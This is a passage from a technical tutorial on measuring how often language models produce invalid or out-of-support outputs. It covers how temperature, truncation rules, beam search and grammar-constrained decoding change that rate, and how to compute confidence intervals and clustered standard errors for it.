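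Extra topics are much easier to detect than impossible details. A sports report with an impossible final score would still be about sport, so its embedding might hardly change. So although tuning with human feedback raised precision and lowered recall, we can't infer from this how often any of the models wrote something impossible.

The embedding-distance score of Ren and colleagues, described earlier, has a similar limitation, since they validated it on telling news sources apart.

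Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, use the model's uncertainty while it writes. (The variance detector for diffusion models also looks at the process of generation.) At each step, they calculate the entropy of the next-token distribution, which is high when many tokens are plausible. They collect these entropies from answers judged correct and let F(h) be the share of them at or below h. A new answer then gets the score

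CES = √(F(mean entropy) · F(maximum entropy))

A high score suggests a hallucination, which here means an answer that a judge would call factually wrong. The researchers tested ten models on eight question-answering datasets, with 500 answers per model on each dataset. GPT-4.1-nano, a small language model, labeled the answers. For GPT-4o-mini, the detection scores ranged from 0.621 to 0.744, where 0.5 is again chance. Plain average entropy did about as well, ranging from 0.601 to 0.748.

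The same 500 answers were used to build F and to evaluate the method, so the figures don't measure performance on new data. The tests also used only greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. The method is weak on answers shorter than ten tokens, such as "417;", which has four. Villani and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot detect errors whose entropies look like those of correct answers, which may happen if the training data was wrong.

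| Estimate | Validated against |
|---|---|
| Precision for images | Artificial clusters with known answers, and inspection of images |
| Density | Artificial distributions, added outliers and altered image sets |
| Typicality | Pairs of image datasets known to differ |
| Precision for text | News articles with known topics |
| Embedding distance | The source of each article |
| Token entropy | Another language model's judgement of correctness |

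Of these checks, only the artificial distributions come with an exactly known support.

### When an estimate can stand in for a rule

Before relying on one of these estimates, the experimenter should test it on a synthetic task where a rule gives the true answer. For images, the shapes data of Aithal and colleagues would be suitable. The experimenter could take held-out valid images, replace 1%, 5% and then 20% of them with invalid images that contain two squares, and run the estimator on each mixture. The embedding, the value of k and the sample sizes should match those in the real measurement.

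The impossible examples must resemble the errors that a model would make. Random noise is too easy to detect, because almost any embedding places it far from real images. Distorted images alone would not be enough either, because they would make the standard image-quality scores look more reliable than they are. Fu and colleagues found that these scores track wrong counts poorly.

This test gives two numbers. Let t be the share of impossible outputs that the estimator flags and f the share of valid outputs that it flags by mistake. Then

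share flagged = t · R + f · (1 − R)

and, if t is greater than f,

R = (share flagged − f) / (t − f)

Suppose t is 70%, f is 30% and the true R is 1.2%, as for the imperfect integer model. The estimator flags about 30.5% of the outputs, and the formula recovers 1.2%. But if the experimenter believes f is 31%, the formula gives a negative rate. A detector this weak could reveal a large change in R, but it can't measure a rate of about 1%.

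The correction also assumes that t and f are the same on the real task as on the synthetic one. Held-out real data provides a new value for f, but measuring t requires outputs known to be impossible, which people can look for by labelling a random sample of the model's outputs by hand. If t or f differs much between the two tasks, it is better to estimate R directly from the hand-labelled sample.

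## Setting the decoder: how the sampling strategy changes the rate

A checker only tests text that a decoder has produced from the model's probabilities, so the same model can have an out-of-support rate of 0 with one decoder and over 20% with another. The wrong decoder can hide almost every error a model has learned, or make every output of a perfect model fall outside the support.

### One step with different decoders

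Take a worse model of the integer strings than the one in the earlier tables. Its vocabulary has 14 tokens: the ten digits, the semicolon, "x", "=" and "!". After the prompt "x=", it gives these probabilities:

- 0.24 to each of the valid first digits 2, 3, 4 and 5
- 0.006 to each of the other six digits
- 0.001 to each of the four tokens that are not digits

After a first digit, the model makes no more mistakes and always adds two random digits and a semicolon. All its errors therefore start at the first step, and R equals the *invalid mass* there, which is the probability that the decoder gives to tokens after which no output in the reference set is possible. With ancestral sampling, which draws from the model's unmodified probabilities, the invalid mass is 6 × 0.006 + 4 × 0.001 = 4%.

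The most common adjustment is temperature. The decoder divides every score z by a positive number T before applying the softmax:

p_T(k) = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

This is the same as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. As *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) explains, T = 1 leaves the learned distribution alone, and as T approaches zero, nearly all the probability goes to the top token. At T = 0.5, the decoder squares the probabilities, so the invalid mass is

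(6 × 0.006² + 4 × 0.001²) / (4 × 0.24² + 6 × 0.006² + 4 × 0.001²) ≈ 0.1%

At T = 2, the decoder takes the square root of each probability and renormalizes. A valid digit that was 40 times as probable as a wrong one at T = 1 is then only about 6 times as probable, so the probability mass on invalid digits rises to 23%.

Temperature also changes the mix of failures. Non-digit tokens, which make an output unparseable, account for 2% of the failures at T = 0.5, 10% at T = 1 and 21% at T = 2. A sample with many unparseable outputs may therefore just have been drawn at a high temperature.

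Truncation works differently. At each step the decoder keeps an allowed set A of tokens, sets the rest to zero and rescales:

p_A(x) = p(x) / Σ p(y), summed over all y in A, if x is in A, and 0 otherwise

The common rules differ only in how they choose A.

| Rule | Tokens kept |
|---|---|
| Top-k | The k most probable tokens |
| Top-p | The smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p |
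| Min-p | Every x with p(x) ≥ m · p_max, where p_max is the probability of the top token and m is the setting |
| η-sampling | Every x with p(x) > min(ε, √ε · exp(−H)), where H is the entropy of the next-token distribution in nats |

Top-p is also called nucleus sampling, and Hewitt and colleagues credit it to Holtzman and colleagues (2020). They proposed η-sampling themselves.

The table below applies these rules to the worked step. The last column shows how many of the 400 valid integers the decoder can still produce.

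| Decoder | Invalid mass | Valid integers still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestral sampling | 4.0% | 400 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.1% | 400 |
| Temperature 2 | 23.2% | 400 |
| Top-p, 0.95 | 0 | 400 |
| Top-p, 0.98 | 2.4% | 400 |
| Top-k, 4 | 0 | 64 |
| Top-k, 5 | 0.6% | 100 |
| Min-p, 0.1 | 0 | 400 |
| Min-p, 0.02 | 3.6% | 400 |
| η-sampling, ε = 0.0009 | 4.0% | 400 |
| Greedy | 0 | 1 |

The two top-p rows show that a small change in p can sharply change the result. The four valid digits have a combined probability of 0.96. With p = 0.95 the decoder keeps only those four, but with p = 0.98 it must also include four wrong digits to reach 0.98. Choosing correctly between the two settings would require already knowing the model's error rate.

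Top-k with k = 4 looks perfect if you only check R. But all ten digits are valid in the second and third positions, and the decoder discards six of them each time, which leaves 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible integers. Greedy decoding produces one integer forever. (If it breaks ties by taking the lowest digit, that integer is 200.)

η-sampling removes nothing here because even "!" has a probability of 0.001, just above the threshold. Hewitt and colleagues suggest thinking of ε as about 0.0009, but they work with vocabularies of around 50,000 tokens. The setting doesn't carry over to a vocabulary of 14.

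In 2025, researchers disputed whether min-p produces better text than the older rules. Better text isn't enough reason to choose a rule for measuring R, because a decoder can improve the text while hiding the errors an experimenter wants to count. In the worked step, min-p removes every invalid token if m is above 0.025 (the ratio of 0.006 to 0.24) and keeps all the wrong digits if m is below that.

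### The order of the adjustments

Many programs combine temperature with truncation. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, gives the conventional order as temperature, then top-k, then top-p, and notes that the order matters.

The order in which the decoder applies temperature and top-p can change the rate a great deal. Suppose it combines T = 2 with top-p at 0.95. If it applies the temperature first, the four valid digits have only 77% of the probability. The decoder must then keep all six wrong digits to reach 95%, and the invalid mass is 19%. If it truncates first, only the valid digits remain, and the invalid mass is 0 at any temperature. A report that gives "temperature 2, top-p 0.95" without the order is compatible with both results.

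Raising the temperature can only magnify errors that are already there. If a model gave every invalid token a probability of exactly zero, those tokens would stay at zero at any temperature. *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages* (2026) uses a related idea to study temperature on its own, applying it to a controlled artificial language to remove training error and network details. Raising the temperature of such a model can change how often each valid string appears, which matters for other measurements but not for R.

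### When cooling raises the rate

Cooling helped in the worked step because every invalid token was less probable than every valid one. Suppose instead that the model often stops too early. After writing "41", it assigns probability 0.30 to the semicolon and 0.07 to each of the ten digits, all of which are valid. The semicolon is invalid because it would end the output at "41;", which parses as 41, outside the range.

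| Decoder | Invalid mass |
|---|---|
| Temperature 2 | 17% |
| Ancestral sampling | 30% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 65% |
| Top-k, 5 | 52% |
| Top-p, 0.9 | 32% |
| Min-p, 0.3 | 100% |
| Greedy | 100% |

Most of the probability is on valid tokens, but it is split among ten of them, so the most probable token is the semicolon, which is invalid. Any sampling rule that favours the top token therefore makes an invalid output more likely.

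A short calculation gives the general condition. Write m for the invalid mass at temperature T. As 1/T increases, which means cooling, the log-odds of an invalid token change at the rate

d/d(1/T) log(m / (1 − m)) = average of log p over invalid tokens − average of log p over valid tokens

Here p is the model's original probability, and each average is weighted by the probabilities at temperature T within its group. In the worked step at T = 1, the average is about −5.3 for the invalid tokens and −1.4 for the valid ones, so lowering the temperature reduces the total probability of invalid tokens. In the early semicolon example, the averages are −1.2 for invalid tokens and −2.7 for valid ones, so lowering the temperature increases that probability.

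Running the same model at two temperatures gives some indication of which case you have, which you can't tell from R alone. If R is lower at the lower temperature, most of the errors come from improbable tokens. If it is higher, the model has probably learned a specific mistake, and the failures should be repetitive enough that you can spot it by reading a few.

### The most probable output can be a bad one

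Beam search looks for a probable whole output instead of choosing one token at a time. As Aboulalaâ describes it, the decoder keeps the k most probable partial outputs, extends each by one token, and again keeps the best k. The aim is to approximate the *mode*, the single most probable output. Translation systems have long used beam search.

Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2024) show in *MAP's not dead yet* that a model's most probable output can be bad even if the model has learned its data perfectly. Suppose a sentence has 20 good translations, all equally probable, and a share ε of the training examples instead contains one of 10 bad outputs, each equally often. Each good translation then has probability (1 − ε)/20, and each bad output has probability ε/10, so the most probable output is bad when ε is above 1/3.

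Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ good outputs, as there might be for the abstract of a scientific paper. Each one is so improbable that ε must be below 7.9 × 10⁻³⁰ for the mode to be good. If one training example in a trillion is bad, the mode is bad, although an ancestral sampler would return a bad output only once in a trillion draws.

The integers show the same effect on a smaller scale. Suppose each string contains two integers from 200 to 599, such as "417,383;", which allows 160,000 valid pairs. One training string in a thousand is empty and consists of the semicolon alone. A perfect model gives the empty string a probability of 0.001, about 160 times the probability of any particular pair. If the reference set contains only the valid pairs, the results are:

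| Decoder | R |
|---|---|
| Ancestral sampling | 0.1% |
| Greedy | 0 |
| Beam search, width 4 | 0 |
| Beam search, width 5 | 100% |

With a width of 4, the decoder keeps the four valid first digits and drops the semicolon. With a width of 5, it also keeps the semicolon as a finished, empty output, and the wider search gives a worse result because no other output has a higher probability. Dividing each log-probability by the output's length would fix this case, because the empty string scores −6.9 and a pair about −1.5. But Yoshida and colleagues point out that this wouldn't help if the bad output were long, such as a copy of the source sentence in translation.

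They also used an exact search to find the true modes of real models:

| Model | Inputs for which the mode is empty |
|---|---|
| MarianMT, Chinese to English | 57.7% |
| GPT-2, trained to complete stories | 28.7% |
| LLaMA-7B | 70.7% |
| Alpaca (LLaMA trained on instructions) | 16% |
| Guanaco (LLaMA trained for chat) | 7.7% |

For one headline about a bombing in Thailand, the empty translation had a log-probability of −7.91, or about one in 2,700. The best 12-token translation was a perfectly good sentence, but its log-probability was −9.60, or about one in 15,000. Exact search would return the empty translation every time, though an ancestral sampler would hardly ever return it.

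The most probable translation was empty more often for longer source sentences, even though the probability of an empty translation fell slightly with length. This fits the explanation, because the number of valid translations grows much faster than the probability of an empty one falls. When Yoshida and colleagues searched for the most probable output of a given length, the results were almost always fluent if that length allowed a complete sentence. The models had learned to translate, and the empty outputs resulted only from the choice of decoder.

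Exact search can also give a lower rate than ancestral sampling. Yoshida and colleagues imagine 100-word stories in which each word has a 1 in 10 chance of a spelling error. A perfect model of this data makes about ten errors per story, and only about one sampled story in 38,000 has none. (The paper gives 10⁻¹⁰⁰, which is the chance that every word is misspelled.) Exact search returns the most likely story, which has no errors because each word is more likely to be right than wrong. If the reference set contains only correctly spelled stories, R is nearly 100% under ancestral sampling and 0 under exact search.

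### Truncation as an estimate of the support

Truncation is supposed to remove bad tokens and keep good ones. Hewitt and colleagues make this precise by treating it as an attempt to recover the support of the true next-token distribution. They write the model's distribution as the mixture described earlier:

p(x) = λ · p*(x) + (1 − λ) · u(x)

Here p* is the true distribution, u is close to uniform, and λ is close to 1. A token outside the true support gets all its probability from u.

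A truncation rule can make two kinds of mistake, and their "support-weighted" distance adds them up:

distance = β_var · (true probability of the valid tokens removed) + β_sup · (probability given to the invalid tokens kept)

The weights β_var and β_sup express how much each kind of mistake matters. β_sup multiplies the invalid mass, so R leaves out the other half of the distance. In the worked example, top-k with k = 4 has no invalid mass at the first digit. At the second digit it removes valid tokens with a combined true probability of 0.6, but this loss is not included in R.

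Under this model, no invalid token can be very probable. If V is the size of the vocabulary and u never exceeds (1 + δ)/V, then every token outside the support has

p(x) ≤ (1 + δ)(1 − λ) / V

The worked step fits the assumption exactly with 1 − λ = 0.049 and δ = 5/7. The bound is then 0.006, the probability of each wrong digit, and keeping only tokens with probabilities above the bound would leave the four valid digits. The early semicolon fits the assumption only if δ is large, because u would have to concentrate on one token.

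Hewitt and colleagues conclude from the model that a decoder should remove a token only if its probability is low both in absolute terms and relative to the rest of the distribution.

Top-p breaks the principle about high probabilities. After the word "Donald" at the start of a document, GPT-2 Large gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96. With p = 0.95, the decoder removes every other word, so "Donald" can only be followed by "Trump". A fixed probability threshold avoids this, but it removes reasonable words after a word such as "The", where thousands of continuations are reasonable and each has a tiny probability. Top-p with GPT-2 keeps over ten thousand words there. The exp(−H) in the formula for η-sampling lowers the threshold when the entropy H is high.

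The entropy part depends on the assumption that models estimate spread-out distributions better than concentrated ones, which Hewitt and colleagues call probably their most tenuous assumption. They show that a threshold of this form removes every invalid token and no more valid ones than necessary if the assumption holds and the decoder knows the true entropy and the constants. The practical version must use the model's own entropy and a chosen ε instead.

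They chose ε, and the settings of the competing methods, by maximizing MAUVE, the text-quality score. In their tests, people found long documents from η-sampling more plausible than those from top-p, and η-sampling was better at breaking out of repetition. These results are good reasons to use it for generating text, but they aren't evidence that its invalid mass is zero, because natural language has no exact support to check against.

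### What a threshold can guarantee

*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* proves a guarantee that does not assume a uniform error. Suppose the model never underestimates a token's log-probability by more than δ (a different δ from the one above). In other words, p(x) ≥ p*(x) · exp(−δ) for every token. Then any threshold of at least

τ = 1 − exp(−δ)

removes every token outside the true support.

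To prove this, let i be an invalid token. The other tokens have a combined true probability of 1, so the model must give them at least exp(−δ) in total. That leaves at most 1 − exp(−δ) for token i, which is small when the model can't underestimate the valid tokens by much.

In the worked step, the true probability of each valid digit is 0.25 and the model assigns each one 0.24, so exp(−δ) is 0.96 and τ is 0.04. The decoder keeps the four valid digits and removes everything else.

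The guarantee does not limit how many valid tokens the threshold removes. For the early semicolon, the true probability of each digit is 0.1 and the model gives 0.07, so τ is 0.30. No token is above 0.30, so the threshold removes all ten digits along with the semicolon, and the decoder has nothing left to draw. A smaller error can have the same effect if there are many valid tokens. With a τ of 0.04, a step with 30 equally probable continuations would lose all of them.

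Using this result also requires knowing δ. With synthetic data, the experimenter knows p* and can calculate δ from it, but then a rule already identifies the invalid tokens. The result explains why truncation can work, but nobody knows δ for natural language, so it doesn't give a setting that makes R zero on a real model.

No threshold on probability can keep the ten digits and remove the semicolon, because the semicolon is more probable than any of them. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* proposes a way around this problem for one source of error. The last layer of a language model turns a list of d numbers into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and d is usually much smaller than the vocabulary. The model therefore can't represent every possible distribution, a limitation known as the softmax bottleneck. It may give too much probability to a token because it can't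 represent a better distribution.

The proposed decoder looks for true distributions that would have led a well-trained model to the same output. If none of them gives token i a probability of zero, then i must be in the support, even if the model gives it a low probability. The decoder can therefore keep an improbable token while rejecting a more probable one. The argument assumes that the model has fully minimized its training loss, and it covers only errors that the bottleneck causes. In experiments that the paper describes as pilot studies, the method beat threshold rules for text generated with little randomness.

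### Grammar accuracy at low and high temperature

Formal grammars give the cleanest real measurements with a known support. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained GPT-2-style models on strings from artificial grammars. The strings are usually hundreds of symbols long, drawn from a small set, so checking by hand whether one follows the grammar could take half an hour, but a program can check it exactly.

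Their basic results use ancestral sampling. On a simpler grammar taken from the Penn Treebank, a collection of parsed English sentences, a model with 135,000 parameters produced valid strings about 95% of the time, so its R was about 5%. A model with 1.3 million parameters reached 99%, for an R of about 1%.

These figures can be used for a rough test of the KL bound from the first section. The smaller model's divergence from the true distribution was below 0.01 per symbol, and the larger model's was around 0.001. Strings average 28 symbols plus an end token, so under the bound R can be at most about 25% for the smaller model and 3% for the larger one. Both measured rates are well below these limits.

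Allen-Zhu and Li tested how a model completes a damaged prompt at temperatures of 0.1, 0.2 and 1. They took the first 50 symbols of a valid string and gave each a 15% chance of being replaced with a random symbol. After the model completed this damaged prefix, they attached the completion to the original prefix and checked whether the result was grammatical.

A model trained only on correct strings succeeded about 30% of the time. Other models had seen strings with errors in training, and the result for these depended heavily on temperature:

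| Errors in the training data | Success at low temperature | Success at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random changes to single symbols | about 79% | almost none |
| Random changes one level up in the grammar | about 82% | almost none |
| Fixed substitutions one level up in the grammar | about 60% | almost none |

At temperature 1, the models always continued a damaged prompt with more errors, and they mostly continued a correct prompt correctly. With no prompt, they produced strings with errors at close to the rate found in the training data. Allen-Zhu and Li describe this as a "mode switch" that the models learned from the data.

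Low temperature worked even when every training string came from the process that introduced errors. Each individual error was less probable than the correct symbol, so cooling suppressed it, much as exact search removed the spelling errors in the imaginary stories. A low-temperature test of these models would suggest they had learned the clean grammar. But they had learned the data as it was, errors included, and only the test at temperature 1 shows this. (Allen-Zhu and Li trained each model once, so small differences between the percentages may not mean much.)

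### Replies in the wrong language

Deployed models produce a naturally occurring kind of out-of-support output when they answer in a language the user didn't ask for. *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (Marchisio, Ko and colleagues, 2024) tested this in 15 languages. Its checker runs a language-identification program on each line and separately looks for stray words or characters from another language.

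The replies were sampled with a temperature of 0.3 and a top-p of 0.75. The table shows the share of replies with at least one line in the wrong language, for prompts written in the language of the expected reply and for English prompts that asked for a reply in another language.

| Model | Prompt in the same language | English prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 54.0% | 69.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 1.0% | 18.6% |
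| Mistral Large | 30.1% | 41.8% |
| Command R+ | 0.8% | 8.8% |
| GPT-4o | 1.1% | 7.6% |

These models are now two years old, so the rates are a poor guide to current ones, but the findings about decoders are still useful. At a temperature of 0.3, a token that was a tenth as probable as the top token becomes about 1/2,000 as probable, and top-p then removes most such tokens. So improbable tokens can hardly explain why Llama 3 used the wrong language in over half its replies. English must often have been among its most probable continuations, as the semicolon was after "41".

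Marchisio and colleagues also found that high temperatures make language confusion worse. Lowering the temperature therefore reduces errors from improbable tokens, but not errors from tokens the model considers likely. No temperature would have fixed the problem for a model like Llama 3. Llama 3.1 had a much lower rate under the same settings, so the difference came from the model.

The paper's word-level score is easy to misread because its denominator leaves out every reply that failed the line check. If L is the share of replies that pass the line check and W is the share of those that also pass the word check, then the share entirely in the right language is L × W, and R is 1 − L × W. The paper instead combines L and W with a harmonic mean, which is fine for ranking models but isn't a probability. In its example of a model that writes 99 of 100 Arabic replies in English, L is 1% and W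 is 100%, so the harmonic mean is 2%, although only 1% of the replies are correct.

### Forcing every output to be valid

Grammar-constrained decoding removes invalid tokens by rule instead of by probability. At each step, a program finds which tokens could still lead to a string the grammar allows. The decoder sets the probability of every other token to zero, rescales the rest and samples as usual. For the integers, it would allow only 2, 3, 4 and 5 after "x=", only digits in the next two positions, and then only a semicolon.

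This eliminates all unparseable outputs except those cut off by the length limit, and it doesn't change the model. Whether R falls to zero depends on the grammar. A grammar that requires only three digits with no leading zero would still allow integers outside the range, such as 731. With that grammar, R in the worked example would fall from 4% to 3%, all of it from such integers.

Constrained decoding can also distort the distribution, as Park and colleagues pointed out in 2024. Suppose a perfect model of the integers from 200 to 599 is restricted to integers from 200 to 500. The model assigns these 301 integers equal probability, so each should appear 0.33% of the time. But the decoder must allow 5 as a first digit because "500;" is valid, and the model gives 5 a probability of 25%. The only valid continuation is then "00;", so the decoder writes "500;" in 25% of its outputs, about 75 times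 too often.

The decoder treats a token as fully acceptable if even one valid output can follow it. To get the right distribution, it would have to weight each token by the chance that the model, left to itself, would go on to finish a valid output:

correct weight of x = p(x | text so far) · P(valid output | text so far, then x)

After "x=", this chance is 1 for the digits 2, 3 and 4 but 0.01 for 5. Methods that correct constrained decoding try to account for it, but it is hard to calculate for a long output. A simple alternative is to draw complete outputs without the constraint and discard the invalid ones. The remaining outputs have exactly the right distribution. On average this takes 1/(1 − R) draws per valid output, which is 1.33 here but would be 1,000 if R were 99.9%.

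As with SELFIES, an R of zero under a constraint is not evidence about the model. But a constrained run can still be used to estimate the unconstrained rate if the program records the share of probability that belonged to allowed tokens at each step. The product of these shares over a whole output, averaged over many constrained outputs, estimates 1 − R for ancestral sampling.

For the range from 200 to 500, the product is 1 for outputs starting with 2, 3 or 4. For "500;" it is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, since the constraint left one digit in ten at each of the last two positions. The average is

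0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.01 = 0.7525

which is exactly 301/400, the share of valid outputs from the unconstrained model. The method needs a grammar that matches the reference set and a program that blocks every dead end.

### Choosing a decoder for the measurement

Ancestral sampling is the decoding rule to use for finding out what a model has learned. Aboulalaâ calls it the correct choice for studying the model's fitted distribution and notes that it is the only rule that draws exactly from that distribution. It is also the setting in which the KL bound applies. With any other decoder, a low R could reflect either good training or a strict cut-off, and telling them apart requires a second measurement.

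Ancestral sampling is a poor guide to what users see, though. If a user's software applies top-p at 0.95, the 4% error in the worked step would never reach them. Over a long output, even a small invalid mass at each step can add up to a large R, which is one reason deployed systems truncate. Measuring what users see requires running the decoder they get, with the same temperature, truncation, order of operations, length limit and any grammar constraint.

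If there is time for only one run beyond the test of the deployed decoder, I would use ancestral sampling. The difference between the two rates shows how much of the apparent reliability comes from decoding. Testing more settings is better still. *Reliability Under Randomness* compares models at four settings: greedy decoding and temperatures of 0.1, 0.5 and 1. Greedy decoding gives the same answer every time to the same prompt, so a thousand greedy outputs from "x=" count as one observation. An out-of-support test of greedy decoding therefore has to vary the prompts.

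## Counting samples, long outputs and rare failures

If 40 of 1,000 samples are failures, the estimated out-of-support rate R is 4%, but another 1,000 samples from the same model might contain 33 failures or 48. The likely error depends on the number of samples and the number of prompts they come from. Counting is often not the best method for long outputs or very rare failures.

### An interval for the rate

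If k of n independent samples fail, the estimate of R is p̂ = k/n. Its standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true rate, is √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n). With 40 failures in 1,000 samples, the estimate is 4% and the standard error is 0.62 percentage points. The textbook 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 2.8% to 5.2%.

The textbook interval relies on the central limit theorem, which works badly when failures are few. With no failures, the interval has zero width, which wrongly implies certainty that the model never fails. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with 100 questions and found that the nominal 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They drew the true accuracy evenly from 0 to 1, and the interval does worse for rates near zero. For the integer model with an R of 1.2%,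 a sample of 100 has no failures 30% of the time, so the textbook interval contains the true rate only about 70% of the time.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 40 of 1,000 it runs from 3.0% to 5.4%. For 100 samples from the integer model, it contains the true rate about 97% of the time. The Python library SciPy has a function for it.

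When there are no failures, a simpler rule gives an upper limit. The chance of seeing none in n samples is (1 − R)ⁿ, which drops below 5% once R is above about 3/n. A clean run of 1,000 samples therefore still allows an R of 0.3% at 95% confidence, and showing that R is below 0.01% takes about 30,000 samples without a failure. (The Wilson interval for 0 of 1,000 goes up to 0.38%, mainly because it is two-sided.)

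Telling two models apart takes far more samples than most people expect. For rates p₁ and p₂, a two-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the difference needs roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

samples from each model. For 4% and 5% that is about 6,700. With 1,000 samples each, the test would detect the difference only 19% of the time. Telling 4% from 8% takes about 550 per model, but telling 0.4% from 0.5% takes about 70,000.

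These figures account only for sampling noise. If the checker wrongly rejects 1% of valid outputs, taking more samples makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove that bias.

### Many samples from few prompts

The 1,000 samples might come from 20 prompts with 50 samples each. If 40 of one prompt's 50 samples fail and the other 19 prompts never fail, the estimate is still 4%. But it depends on one bad prompt out of 20, and another 20 prompts could easily include no bad prompts or three.

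Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the variance into a part that comes from the choice of prompts and a part that comes from sampling the answers. With m prompts and K samples per prompt, and r for the failure rate of a randomly chosen prompt, the variance of the estimate is

(Var(r) + E[r(1 − r)] / K) / m

Increasing K shrinks only the second part. The table shows the standard error if 5% of all prompts fail 80% of the time and the rest never fail.

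| Design | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 1,000 prompts, 1 sample each | 0.62 points |
| 100 prompts, 10 samples each | 1.8 points |
| 20 prompts, 50 samples each | 3.9 points |
| 20 prompts, unlimited samples | 3.9 points |

In practice nobody knows Var(r), so the experimenter estimates the standard error from the results. For each prompt, take the number of failures minus the number expected at the overall rate. Square these differences, add them up, take the square root and divide by the total number of samples. In the example, the overall rate predicts 2 failures per prompt, so the differences are 38 for the bad prompt and −2 for each of the others:

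SE = √(38² + 19 · 2²) / 1,000 ≈ 3.9 points

This is the clustered standard error (apart from a tiny correction), and here it is six times the naive one. Miller measured a ratio of about three on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, but only 1.1 on RACE-H, another reading test. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for these calculations, attributes the threefold ratio to repeated sampling of the same item, but Miller found it for different questions about the same passage. The ratio for repeated samples depends on how much the prompts differ, which has to be measured in each experiment.

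Clustered standard errors are still unreliable when a test has only 20 prompts. An interval of 4% plus or minus 7.6 points includes negative rates, which are impossible. Bowyer and colleagues found that when data is scarce, clustered intervals also contain the true value less often than they should. They suggest a Bayesian model with a separate rate for each group, but using more prompts and fewer samples from each is usually better.

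None of this applies if the prompts in the test are the only ones of interest. With the single prompt "x=", every sample is an independent draw and the Wilson interval is correct. If a product only uses those 20 prompts, the choice of prompts adds no uncertainty, and the standard error in the example drops to 0.28 points.

### Why long outputs fail more often

Call an unfinished output "inside" if some continuation would still put it in the reference set. The output leaves the support at the first token that makes this impossible. Let hₜ be the chance of leaving at step t, given that the output is still inside. An output ends up in the reference set only if it gets through every step, so

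R = 1 − ∏ (1 − hₜ)

If hₜ is 0.1% at every step, then over 500 steps R = 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, which is about 39%.

Each hₜ is conditional on the output not having failed before step t, so the product follows from the chain rule of probability and does not require errors at different steps to be independent. The formula also allows outputs of different lengths, provided that finished outputs stay in the count as ones that can no longer fail.

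However, the assumption that hₜ is constant is often wrong. In the integer example, all the risk is at the first digit. Risk can also vary between prompts. If half of them carry a risk of 0.2% per step and the other half carry none, the average at the first step is again 0.1%, but R over 500 steps is 32% instead of 39%. Outputs from the risky prompts tend to fail early, so by step 500 the average risk among outputs that haven't failed is down to about 0.05%. Extrapolating from the first few steps would therefore overestimate R.

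Rates are also hard to compare when output lengths differ. A model with a constant risk of 0.1% per step has an R of about 5% on 50-token outputs and 86% on 2,000-token outputs. A second model with twice the risk per step has an R of 18% if it writes 100 tokens, which is lower than the first model's 39% at 500 tokens. For a fairer comparison, researchers can report the share of outputs still inside after, for example, 50, 100 and 200 tokens, or estimate each hₜ by dividing the number of outputs that leave at step t by the number that reach it inside.

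### Does one mistake lead to more?

A language model is trained to predict each token from the real text before it, but during generation it continues from its own output, including any mistakes. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. The worry is that the model may treat a mistake as correct and move further from the training data with every step. In chess commentary, for example, if the model writes that a queen was captured when it wasn't, an error that is rare in chess books, the next moves may be based on the wrong position.

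The 5-gram model described earlier behaves this way, but neural networks are less predictable. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023) cites work by Zhang and colleagues on how transformers may over-commit to their earlier errors. It also cites a 2019 paper in whose title He and colleagues contrast exposure bias with "self-recovery" and ask whether the distortions really build up.

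Allen-Zhu and Li's tests with damaged prompts provide evidence for both sides. The model trained only on correct strings sometimes recovered, although it had never seen an error, while the models trained on faulty strings kept making errors at temperature 1. Those continued errors may be correct predictions, because if the training data mixes clean strings with faulty ones, an error is good evidence that the string is faulty and that more errors will follow.

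Repetition is probably the clearest case of drift. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) describes a story in which a small model named a character "Trurururu" and then wrote "ru" more than 50 times in a row. No person would write this, yet the model gave the text a high probability. Each repetition apparently made the next one more likely.

What happens after an output first leaves the support doesn't affect R, because the output cannot return, but it does affect the error rate per token. Suppose two models write 100-token outputs, and each leaves the support in 10% of them, always at token 51. One model gets only that token wrong and then recovers, while the other gets every token wrong from there to the end. R is 10% for both, but the error rate per token is 0.1% for the first and 5% for the second.

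Drift *before* the first exit does affect R. A model may write something valid but odd, which may make an invalid token more likely later. The hₜ in the formula include this effect because they describe the model's own outputs. Risks measured on real text would leave it out. A direct test of exposure bias would therefore give the model both real prefixes and its own, all still inside the support, and compare the probability it assigns to invalid tokens after each kind.

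### Adding up the invalid mass

Counting invalid outputs discards information about how likely each output was to be invalid. If the model gave an invalid token 30% probability but drew a valid one instead, the output counts the same as one that was never at risk. A better estimate uses the invalid mass, the probability of drawing a token that rules out a valid output.

1. Sample an output in the usual way.
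2. At each step, before drawing the token, record the invalid mass.
3. Stop when the output leaves the reference set or ends, and add up the recorded values, including the one from the step where it left.
4. Average these sums over all the sampled outputs.

The average is an unbiased estimate of R. At each step, the invalid mass is the probability that an output still inside the support leaves it at that step. Averaging this mass over all outputs, with zero for those that have already left or ended, therefore gives the probability that the first exit happens at that step. Each output has at most one first exit, so these probabilities add up to R over all steps.

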